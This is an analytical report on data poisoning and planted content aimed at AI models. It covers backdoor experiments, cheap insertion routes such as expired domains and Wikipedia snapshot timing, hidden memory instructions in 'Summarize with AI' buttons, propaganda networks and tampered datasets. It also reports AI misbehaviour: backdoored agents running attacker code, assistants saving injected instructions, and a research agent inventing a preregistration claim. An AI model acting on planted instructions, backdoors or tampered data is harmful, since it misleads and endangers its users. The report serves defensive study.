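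But the study covers only a narrow set of behaviours, which Anthropic describes as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. The German backdoor slowly faded when training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They write that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

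### Getting poison into the training data

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, but an outsider would have to find a way to add them. Two years earlier, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had asked whether an outsider could do this at all, since a very large body of research assumed so.

Researchers found two ways to poison training data, one of which was to buy expired web domains that appear in datasets made of links. For 60 dollars a year, they could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two image datasets, each with hundreds of millions of pictures. They bought a few of these domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests, counting more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of one dataset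 and trained an image model on it. This changed how the model classified a chosen picture in 60 percent of cases.

The other way was through Wikipedia. Many training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which are taken on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot can stay in it permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's documents this way, though they thought bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below that.

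Some of these openings are now harder to exploit. Six image datasets now come with a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a developer can reject any that have changed. The check also rejects usable pictures, because some change for innocent reasons. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints, so a developer who applied the check strictly would lose more than half of the images still online.

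Poison can also consist of false information. In a simulated attack, Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or about six times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. This is still a small amount, and such misinformation can presumably do harm without anyone typing a trigger.

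### What later experiments found

Two experiments in 2026 followed poison further along the route to a finished model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They did this by inserting comments into stored copies of pages, without posting anything on live sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

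P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The values were 3.4 percent, 71.9 percent and 5.5 percent, and their product is about 0.13 percent. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who posted only on pages that take comments would need about 6,300 of them, assuming that the crawler visited them all and no site blocked the posts. The attacker could use a program to post that many comments, which would be a lot for one person.

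Neither study shows that 250 texts as short as a blog comment would plant a backdoor, though. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Success also depends on where the attacker places the text. Online adverts failed completely, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers extract. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and in Graf and colleagues' tests this removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

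Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. Ordinary instruction tuning on clean data shrank the gap between the poisoned and clean models from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

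Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's code. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, and a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts for the largest model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer would not have detected the backdoor from those results.

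It is hard to know which trend would hold for commercial models. Graf and colleagues tried to change a preference that applies to ordinary questions, which clean instruction tuning may partly overwrite, whereas clean data is much less likely to contain anything that contradicts a backdoor. If that explains the difference, later training protects better against propaganda than against sabotage, but nobody has tested this on models as large as the most capable ones.

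Hu and colleagues' result also required far more poison than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. Their 0.1 percent corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. That run used a rarer trigger, which had succeeded on only 10.5 percent of prompts even with 500,000 documents, so the more effective trigger might have worked well with fewer. Still, 2,500 is ten times 250. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and this is some evidence that they do.

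When an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, the damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) increased this share, ε, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The rise roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The same 250 documents would do less damage in a larger dataset because they would make up a smaller share of it. The researchers also used larger shares than backdoor experiments do. The near-constant number of documents found in backdoor experiments therefore can't be applied to every kind of poisoning.

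### From easy to common

These experiments do not by themselves show that attackers often poison models. Poisoning should be common if it is easy and attackers choose easy attacks.

The poison itself is easy and cheap to produce. Anyone can write 250 documents in an afternoon, and the domains cost 60 dollars. The rest of the attack is harder, mainly because the attacker can't tell whether it is working. Carlini and colleagues note that one image dataset took nearly a year to collect. A developer must then filter the data, train the model and release it. If the poison doesn't survive these steps, the attacker may not find out until the release, and then has to start again.

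A fraudster might want an insurer's chatbot to send him other customers' records. He could try to poison a model that the insurer might rent. Suppose, with invented figures, that he has a 50 percent chance of getting enough documents into the training data, a 20 percent chance that the backdoor survives later training, and a 10 percent chance that the insurer chooses that model. His overall chance of success is then 1 percent, after a wait of a year or more. He could instead hide an instruction in a PDF and attach it to a claim today. Even if that works only one time in 20, he can change the wording and try again tomorrow.

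Attackers weigh the effort an attack takes against what they gain from it and against other ways of getting the same result. Poisoning a chatbot so that it produces gibberish is easy, but few criminals could make money from it. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who wants to change the answers a model gives all its users, which a typed command normally can't do. Even then, planting false pages for the chatbot to retrieve might work sooner, because the attacker wouldn't have to wait for a new model.

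The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because an attack can be cheap but rare if few people have a reason to carry it out. Carlini and colleagues checked whether anybody had used the expired-domain trick, which had been available for years. They looked for domains that had changed both owner and pictures since the release of two image datasets. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator showing adverts, and in the other they found none. The search covered only one technique, and the data is now about four years old. But it is direct evidence about use, and it goes against the argument, because the search found no attacks even though one would have cost only 60 dollars.

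Some attackers don't mind waiting. A state that wants to influence what people in another country believe may plan years ahead and may already run networks of fake accounts. Graf and colleagues compare their method to such propaganda campaigns, in which one operator controls many accounts. Such an organisation could post a few thousand extra comments at almost no cost and tolerate a low chance that any one of them reaches a model.

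An insider can avoid most of the uncertainty. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, who "could potentially be infiltrated". An insider there doesn't have to rely on a crawler collecting the poisoned data or a web filter failing to remove it, and there is less later training that could undo its effect. The researchers add that the practicality of this route is less well studied.

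This reply makes it quite believable that somebody has tried to poison a commercial model, or will, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that poisoning is the most common attack. States and hostile contractors are few compared with the people who can type a command into a public chatbot, so poisoning is unlikely to rank first by number of attempts. It could still rank first by number of companies affected if one patient attacker poisoned a model that thousands of them rent.

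Experiments can show that a poisoning attack is possible and roughly how much effort it takes, which is a reason to take it seriously and to expect more attempts if it becomes easier. They can't show whether anyone has poisoned a model outside a laboratory. Souly and colleagues would have measured the same threshold however many real attacks there had been.

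## Which real cases of training-data poisoning are documented?

A case of training-data poisoning should count as confirmed only if someone deliberately planted false or hostile material, a model trained on that material, and the model behaved differently as a result.

Suppose a contractor with a grudge edits 300 of the home insurer's customer-service transcripts, and the chatbot later tells policyholders that their insurance doesn't cover storm damage. The insurer could confirm the attack fairly easily by checking the edit history to see who changed the transcripts and the training log to see whether the model was trained on the changed version. It could then retrain the model on a clean backup and see whether the false answer went away. A policyholder could do none of this, so she couldn't tell the attack from an ordinary chatbot mistake.

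The first test excludes honest errors, but it doesn't require a known motive, since attackers rarely explain themselves. The second excludes text that a model only looks up after training. The third is the hardest to pass, because it ideally requires comparing the model with one that never saw the material. An attack that fails the second or third test may still have been a real attempt.

### Cases before current chatbots

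In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and other services. Within a day it was praising Hitler. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it, and that Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack". According to the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue that later became MITRE's ATLAS, Tay trained on its conversations, which its users poisoned. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists the case as an incident and attributes it to users of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

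But Tay would also repeat anything a user typed after "repeat after me", which required no learning and would count today as direct prompt injection. CNN adds that other users tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful remarks, which needn't have involved learning either. Tay clearly passes the first test, but it is hard to know how much of its behaviour came from training. Microsoft could perhaps have found out by checking its logs for how often Tay abused people who had said nothing offensive to it.

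Spammers try to poison spam filters into classifying their messages as harmless, so that more of them reach people's inboxes. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried this on Gmail by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research, so this is a first-hand account.

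But he calls them attempts, and he doesn't report that the filter let more spam through. He recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the one it replaces, and testing it on a fixed set of known examples before launch. If Google was already taking these measures, they may have stopped the attacks. The Gmail case passes the first test, but his account doesn't show whether it passes the other two.

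The VirusTotal case is better documented. VirusTotal is a service through which people share suspicious files with security companies. According to the *Case Studies Page*, researchers at McAfee, a security company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had submitted many samples in a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. The researchers found that this person had used a program called metame to turn one piece of ransomware into many mutant versions. Most of the mutants wouldn't run, but several security vendors started to classify them as ransomware anyway. The *Case Studies Page* concludes that the mutants had poisoned the dataset from which the vendors' models learned to recognise that family.

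On this account the case passes all three tests, but there is some doubt. A classifier might label a file as ransomware because it is 90 percent identical to known ransomware, without having learned anything from the mutants. The motive is also unclear. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* lists the attacker as unknown, and someone testing which mutants the vendors would catch might have uploaded the same files.

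Gmail's filter and the malware detectors are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". The two cases show that real people try to corrupt training data, and that at least one of them may have succeeded. They are weak evidence of how often this happens to generative systems, because the attackers' positions are so different. A spammer makes money from every message that arrives, and can report messages as "not spam", send more and soon see whether they get through. Someone who plants text for a future language model may wait a year to find out whether it worked.

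A chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is more like Gmail, because strangers can contribute directly to its training data. If attackers start to poison generative systems regularly, these ratings seem a likely place to begin.

### An intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. Insiders would find poisoning easiest, so this looks at first like a strong example of it.

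However, the intern seems to have tampered with the software. Lv reports in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that the intern disrupted the training with malicious code. The South China Morning Post describes an audio recording, posted on an anonymous GitHub page, in which the intern allegedly admitted uploading such code. Neither account mentions corrupted data, so the case fails the second test. Some researchers count any tampering with the training procedure as poisoning and might include this case.

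The incident might still fail the third test. Lv reports ByteDance's statement that it did not affect the project or the company's business. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, covered the dismissal under a headline that put the damage at 10 million dollars. ByteDance denied claims of damage above that figure and said that its large language models were unaffected, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*. The company has an obvious interest in playing the incident down, but there is no independent account to compare with its own. The model also may not have been generative. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* quotes ByteDance describing the target only as a research project of its commercial technology team.

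### Jailbreaks that models may have learned

Other reports describe a way for any outsider to poison training data. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, publishes his prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In early 2025, a short prompt referring to his work could get R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to ignore its restrictions, apparently without web access. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concludes that R1 had trained on his collection, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and calls this a real-world case of data poisoning.

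They infer this from how R1 behaved, and they show no training record or statement from DeepSeek. They also point to the timing. In July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, suggested that planted prompts would take about six months to surface in new models. But a model trained in late 2024 could have absorbed almost anything online that summer, so the timing is weak evidence about this particular text.

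There are at least two other explanations. R1's training data may have included other people's posts about Pliny but not his jailbreaks, and R1 may have inferred from those posts what kind of output the prompt was meant to produce. Someone could check this by turning off web search and prompting R1 to complete distinctive passages from the collection. Or R1 may have been easy to jailbreak, in which case mentioning Pliny made no difference. Replacing his name with an invented one would help check that. Until someone runs both checks, the case passes neither the second test nor the third.

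Pliny made a similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. According to The Stack, he said he had seeded text across the internet months earlier and the model's search tool had now picked it up. The chatbot then produced obscene song lyrics. Some observers described this as poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich, a threat researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classified it as indirect prompt injection. Pliny's own account supports Simonovich, because it says the model found the text through search, when it was already trained. Simonovich added that the attack could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the same pages.

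### Artists and Nightshade

Nightshade is a free tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online. The changes are almost invisible to people, but a model that trains on enough of the altered pictures learns to draw the wrong thing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fewer than 100 poisoned images corrupted the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024.

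An artist who runs the tool on a picture passes the first test. But the download figure doesn't show how many people posted altered pictures, or whether any developer trained on them. If one downloader in 100 posted a single altered picture, there would be 2,500 of them, 25 times the number in the experiment. However, the experiment's images all targeted one prompt, whereas artists acting separately would presumably post many subjects, such as dragons, portraits and landscapes, with only a few altered pictures of each. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which such protections weakened when developers adapted their training or simply enlarged the images.

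It is therefore unknown whether Nightshade passes the second and third tests. A developer could check the second by looking for altered pictures in its training set, but an artist has no practical way to do so unless the developer publishes the set.

### Poison Fountain and the crawler traps

The organisers of Poison Fountain announced in January 2026 that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An unnamed source in the article says the members work for major US AI companies. They ask website owners to send AI companies' crawlers to a service that produces an endless supply of faulty text and computer code.

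Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and examined 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 68 percent of those, such as an invented fact or a program with reversed logic. The text and code otherwise look normal, so automatic filters have little to detect. In a test with a public set of filters for training data, 93.6 percent of the code passed, compared with 95 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1 and 51 percent of the written text passed, depending on the filters, which removed most of it because it was laid out like technical documentation.

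They then looked for the output in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to build many training datasets. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 14 pages from the service. Pages in the archive don't automatically enter a training dataset, and nobody has shown that these did. The filters for code are also designed for files from public repositories, so the 93.6 percent figure applies only if somebody uploads the faulty code to a site such as GitHub. Zhang and colleagues mention a program that uploads it automatically.

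The number of collected pages could be much higher than 14, because AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what those crawlers fetch. The service also writes a new page for every request, so nobody can find its output by searching for copies of a known text. But even a few thousand pages might do little damage. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, and in Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's experiments that kind of damage depended on the poisoned share of the data. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in other experiments all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are all different.

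Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so they couldn't check whether it changes a model's behaviour. Poison Fountain passes the first test, partly passes the second and hasn't been tried on the third.

Output from one crawler trap, Nepenthes, has reached a public dataset made for training language models. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched part of the dataset, FineWeb, and found one page of Nepenthes nonsense. The page's timestamp matched, to the second, a visit recorded by Common Crawl.

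Of the generative cases, this one is the best evidence that planted material has reached a training dataset. FineWeb exists to train models, so some model has probably learned from the page. But the researchers found it by searching more than 443 million documents, and one page among so many is very unlikely to have changed what any model does. The tool is also mainly meant to use up crawlers' time and bandwidth, so any poisoning may have been a side effect.

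Few people seem to be behind these efforts. Zhang and colleagues went through 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI that users discussed or reported. In the communities devoted to arguing about AI, only 4.6 percent of the actions involved data poisoning, though the share would be higher if it included Nightshade, which they put in a separate category. In Poison Fountain's community, the developer wrote more than half of the posts.

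Another Reddit group, r/poison, had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Groups of this kind once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews presents this as poisoning a language model but doesn't show that the story entered training, and a search summary draws on pages that the system has just looked up. How quickly a false page changes answers is often a clue to whether it entered training. A false page that Schneier describes in *Poisoning AI Training Data* changed chatbots' answers in less than 24 hours, far too soon for a developer to have trained and released a new model.

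TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* treats the wider movement as a real security concern, but says developers' filters make commercial models much harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph. The article doesn't name any model that the movement has changed.

### Attacks that resemble data poisoning

Some discussions of data poisoning include cases in which nobody corrupted the training data of a system in use, such as the well-known PoisonGPT. Researchers altered a language model so that it would give false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under a name similar to the original's. Hugging Face disabled the model's repository after the researchers disclosed what they had done, according to PromptRiskDB. Unwitting users could have downloaded the model before then, but the exercise was a demonstration. Even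 if a criminal had done it, NIST would classify it as model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

Trend Micro, a security company, says one of its contributions to ATLAS is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against a model hosted in the cloud. The research behind it found 1,453 AI models in exposed online stores of software, many with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. These weaknesses are vulnerabilities, not attacks, and an attacker who replaced a stored model would be altering a finished model without changing its training data.

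Malicious model files are another kind of problem, because they deliver ordinary malware inside a model. Some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as somebody opens the file. If the insurer downloads and opens such a file, the attacker may be able to read customer records or take over the computer, even while the model answers questions about storm damage well.

Compromised software packages work in a similar way. Developers build AI applications from packages that other people maintain, such as one that connects a chatbot to several suppliers' models. An attacker who gets into a maintainer's account can add password-stealing code to the next update, exposing every company that installs it. This attack targets the software supply chain and would work equally well against a company whose application had no AI in it.

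Data poisoning could easily rank first in a count that includes these attacks. Reclassifying even a few of the supply-chain compromises in IBM's 2025 survey as poisoning would have moved it ahead of prompt injection.

### How many cases pass

The table gives the result of each test for the ten candidates. "Unknown" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Case | Deliberate? | Entered training? | Changed the model's behaviour? | Generative? | Source |
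|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, an early chatbot | *Case Studies Page*; CNN |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017 to 2018 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | Bursztein |
| VirusTotal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | *Case Studies Page* |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Yes | No, he used malicious code | No, according to ByteDance | Unknown | Lv |
| Nightshade, from 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
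| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator |
| Qwen 2.5-Max, 2025 | Yes | No, it came through search | No | Yes | The Stack |
| Nepenthes page in FineWeb, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Unknown, but very unlikely | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| DuckDuckGo's search summary, 2026 | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes | AdNews |

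Only one of the ten cases, VirusTotal, passes all three tests, and it involved classifiers. Tay, a generative system, would also pass if its worst remarks came mainly from what it had learned.

The victims and targets in these cases are technology companies and public datasets. None is an ordinary business of the kind IO surveyed, yet about 780 of IO's respondents reported data poisoning within a single year. Either most of those reports were mistaken, or companies are not disclosing many attacks.

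The short list of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Confirming a case usually requires records that only the developer has, and a developer that found poison in its own training data would have little reason to announce it. If attackers had poisoned 50 generative models, and each case had a 1 percent chance of becoming public with enough evidence to pass all three tests, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of having no confirmed cases. The list is somewhat better evidence against conspicuous poisoning, since millions of people would notice if a popular chatbot started producing gibberish. They would be much less likely to notice if it recommended one brand of car slightly too often.

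## Do planted web pages, documents and assistant memories count as poisoning?

Planted web pages, documents and assistant memories count as poisoning only in the wide sense of the term, because the model processes them after its training has finished. There is far more evidence of planted content in real use than of poisoned training data.

### How planted content reaches an answer

An attacker plants content on a website or in a document store, and the software retrieves it when a user asks a related question. The model may then repeat it in the answer. An assistant with a memory may save it and use it in later conversations.

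Retrieval is the step that an attacker controls least. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, describe how it usually works. Programs called encoders turn the question Q and each document T into lists of numbers, and the system scores each document by how similar its list is to the question's:

score(Q, T) = similarity(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and documents. The system passes the few highest-scoring documents to the model, which writes its answer from them. A planted document has to score high enough to be one of those few, and the model then has to base its answer on the planted claim rather than on the other documents.

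Lu and colleagues tried to make the model prefer the false claim by presenting it as an update. In their example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and the correct answer is Greg Wise. The planted document says that earlier cast lists credited Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected the mistake and several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. With one such document per question, the models gave the attacker's answer for 61 to 91 percent of questions, depending on the model and question set.

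The highest of these rates came from a collection of only 115 to 127 genuine passages, to which the researchers added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the collection was false. With about 9,100 genuine passages, the rate was 61 to 63 percent, although the questions were also different. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could add documents to the collection, which is fair for the open web but less so for a home insurer's internal library.

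### Falsehoods and instructions

Planted text can give a model false information or instructions. For example, a web page might falsely claim that an insurer stopped covering storm damage in May. If the insurer's chatbot retrieves the page and repeats the claim, it is working normally but relying on a bad source. The page might instead contain white text on a white background that tells any AI system to ask the customer for a password. If the chatbot does so, it is following an outsider's instructions.

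The hidden line counts as both data poisoning in the wide sense and indirect prompt injection. The false claim about storm damage contains no instruction, so it counts only as data poisoning in the wide sense.

The difference matters to the insurer because a filter for commands could catch the hidden line but would probably miss the false claim, which looks like any other sentence about insurance. Somebody would have to check whether the claim is true.

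Some planted text is hard to classify. "Recommend this roofer first" is an instruction and "this roofer is the best in the county" is a claim, but either could lead a chatbot to recommend the same roofer.

### Instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons

The clearest field evidence of attempts to plant instructions in assistants' memories comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a page summary that the user expects, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar.

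If the assistant saves that line, it may favour the company in later answers. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks the same assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the blog post, and the finance chief has no reason to connect the two events.

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. They spanned more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, advertised as helping a site "build presence in AI memory".

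These are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

Microsoft calls the technique "already widespread", but a count of 31 companies can't establish that without the number of companies or links that the researchers checked. The true number of companies could also be much higher. The email data would not include a button that nobody had shared by email, and the search terms that Microsoft recommends, such as "remember" and "trusted", would miss a prompt with different wording. Each button can also reach everyone who visits the page.

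Microsoft named the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but its report classifies it under both prompt injection and poisoning of an agent's memory in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the same discovery as a new prompt injection method. Both labels are defensible because the companies injected an instruction that corrupted the assistant's memory.

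The case is also hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because the attacker's words arrive in the box where the user normally types. But the user didn't write them and is the one they mislead, so indirect injection is the closer fit. Some of the prompts also mixed commands with claims, and the most aggressive ones included instructions to remember whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

The numbers can change as well as the label. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, puts the number of companies at over 50. That seems to be the number of prompts rather than the number of companies behind them.

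### The Pravda network

The best-known case of planted falsehoods is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone seems to visit the sites, and one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. Many researchers therefore suspect the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

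Much of the concern goes back to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It tested each claim with a neutral question, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a prompt meant to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 33.55 percent repeated the false claim and 48.22 percent debunked it. The rest gave no real answer.

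An ordinary user would probably see a lower rate, since two thirds of the prompts either took the claim for granted or were deliberately hostile. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat.

The audit is even weaker evidence that the Pravda sites caused the errors. Of the 450 responses, about 151 repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a false story from the network, and some of those debunked the claim. So at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Some of these came from two chatbots that don't cite sources. But a chatbot could also have found the same claim in Russian state media, because the network copies its stories from elsewhere.

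Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test and reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5 percent) supported the disinformation, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 came from prompts the researchers had adapted from NewsGuard's, and 20 came from prompts written to match obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Prompts about well-known false claims, which reputable media had already debunked, produced no citations of Pravda.

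They conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published very little. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for using obscure prompts meant to get round safety filters.

The result is good evidence that ordinary questions rarely lead to Pravda, but much weaker evidence against deliberate planting. A data void can explain why a chatbot picked a page without explaining why somebody published it. Anyone who wanted to reach chatbots through their search tools would have good reason to write about subjects that nobody else had covered. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate grooming as separate problems that both occur, which seems right.

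Their figures also show how hard it is to trace a false claim to a source. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, but about 14 of the 21 responses that supported disinformation came from Google's Gemini, which hardly ever cited Pravda. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, or accepted a false premise in the question. The test was also small, with 13 prompts in English on a single day.

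Later studies fit the idea that the topic and the language matter a great deal. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit, deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. In its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent of its 128. By contrast, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named Pravda as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

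*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 responses from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers, 9.8 percent of English ones and 4.0 percent of Latvian ones. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. But such sources would include a state broadcaster's ordinary website, which is hardly an attack on a chatbot.

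*How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, by the US non-profit American Sunlight Project, estimates that chatbots give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced responses about Ukraine a month in the European Union. This figure is only a rough guide because it is the product of several estimates, including one of how often people ask chatbots about Ukraine, which is based on Google searches. An error in any of them carries through to the total. The figure also counts affected answers rather than planted articles, and one article could affect thousands of answers.

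Besides being retrieved, the same articles could poison a model in the narrow sense if a developer trained on them. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the network's content is in the Common Crawl archive and that there are signs of language models having absorbed it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering the network's domains out of that model's training data. If another developer didn't filter them out, the Pravda articles may already be a case of training-data poisoning, though it would be hard to prove that they changed the model's answers.

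### Planted scientific datasets

AI agents that do research are another possible target, because they look for data on their own. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether somebody could mislead these agents by uploading an altered copy of a genuine dataset to a site where scientists share data.

The researchers prepared altered datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For example, a real dataset of traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in mid-2018. The researchers added invented records up to the end of 2024, which showed police stopping Black drivers at a steadily falling rate. They also made a version with a rising rate, to test whether an attacker could push the conclusion either way. Each dataset came with a description that argued for the false result.

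They then asked three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to research each topic. The prompts didn't mention any dataset, and the researcher who wrote them worked independently of the one who altered the data. Three agents, five topics, two versions, three prompts and five repetitions made 450 runs.

The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84.22 percent of runs. In 49.56 percent of all runs, the final write-up contained false findings with no caveat about the data. That is about 59 percent of the runs in which an agent retrieved the dataset. Agents flagged a problem in only 6 percent of runs, and they usually attributed it to poor methods rather than tampering. One agent claimed that the researchers behind the altered dataset had registered their study in advance, though nothing in the files suggested this.

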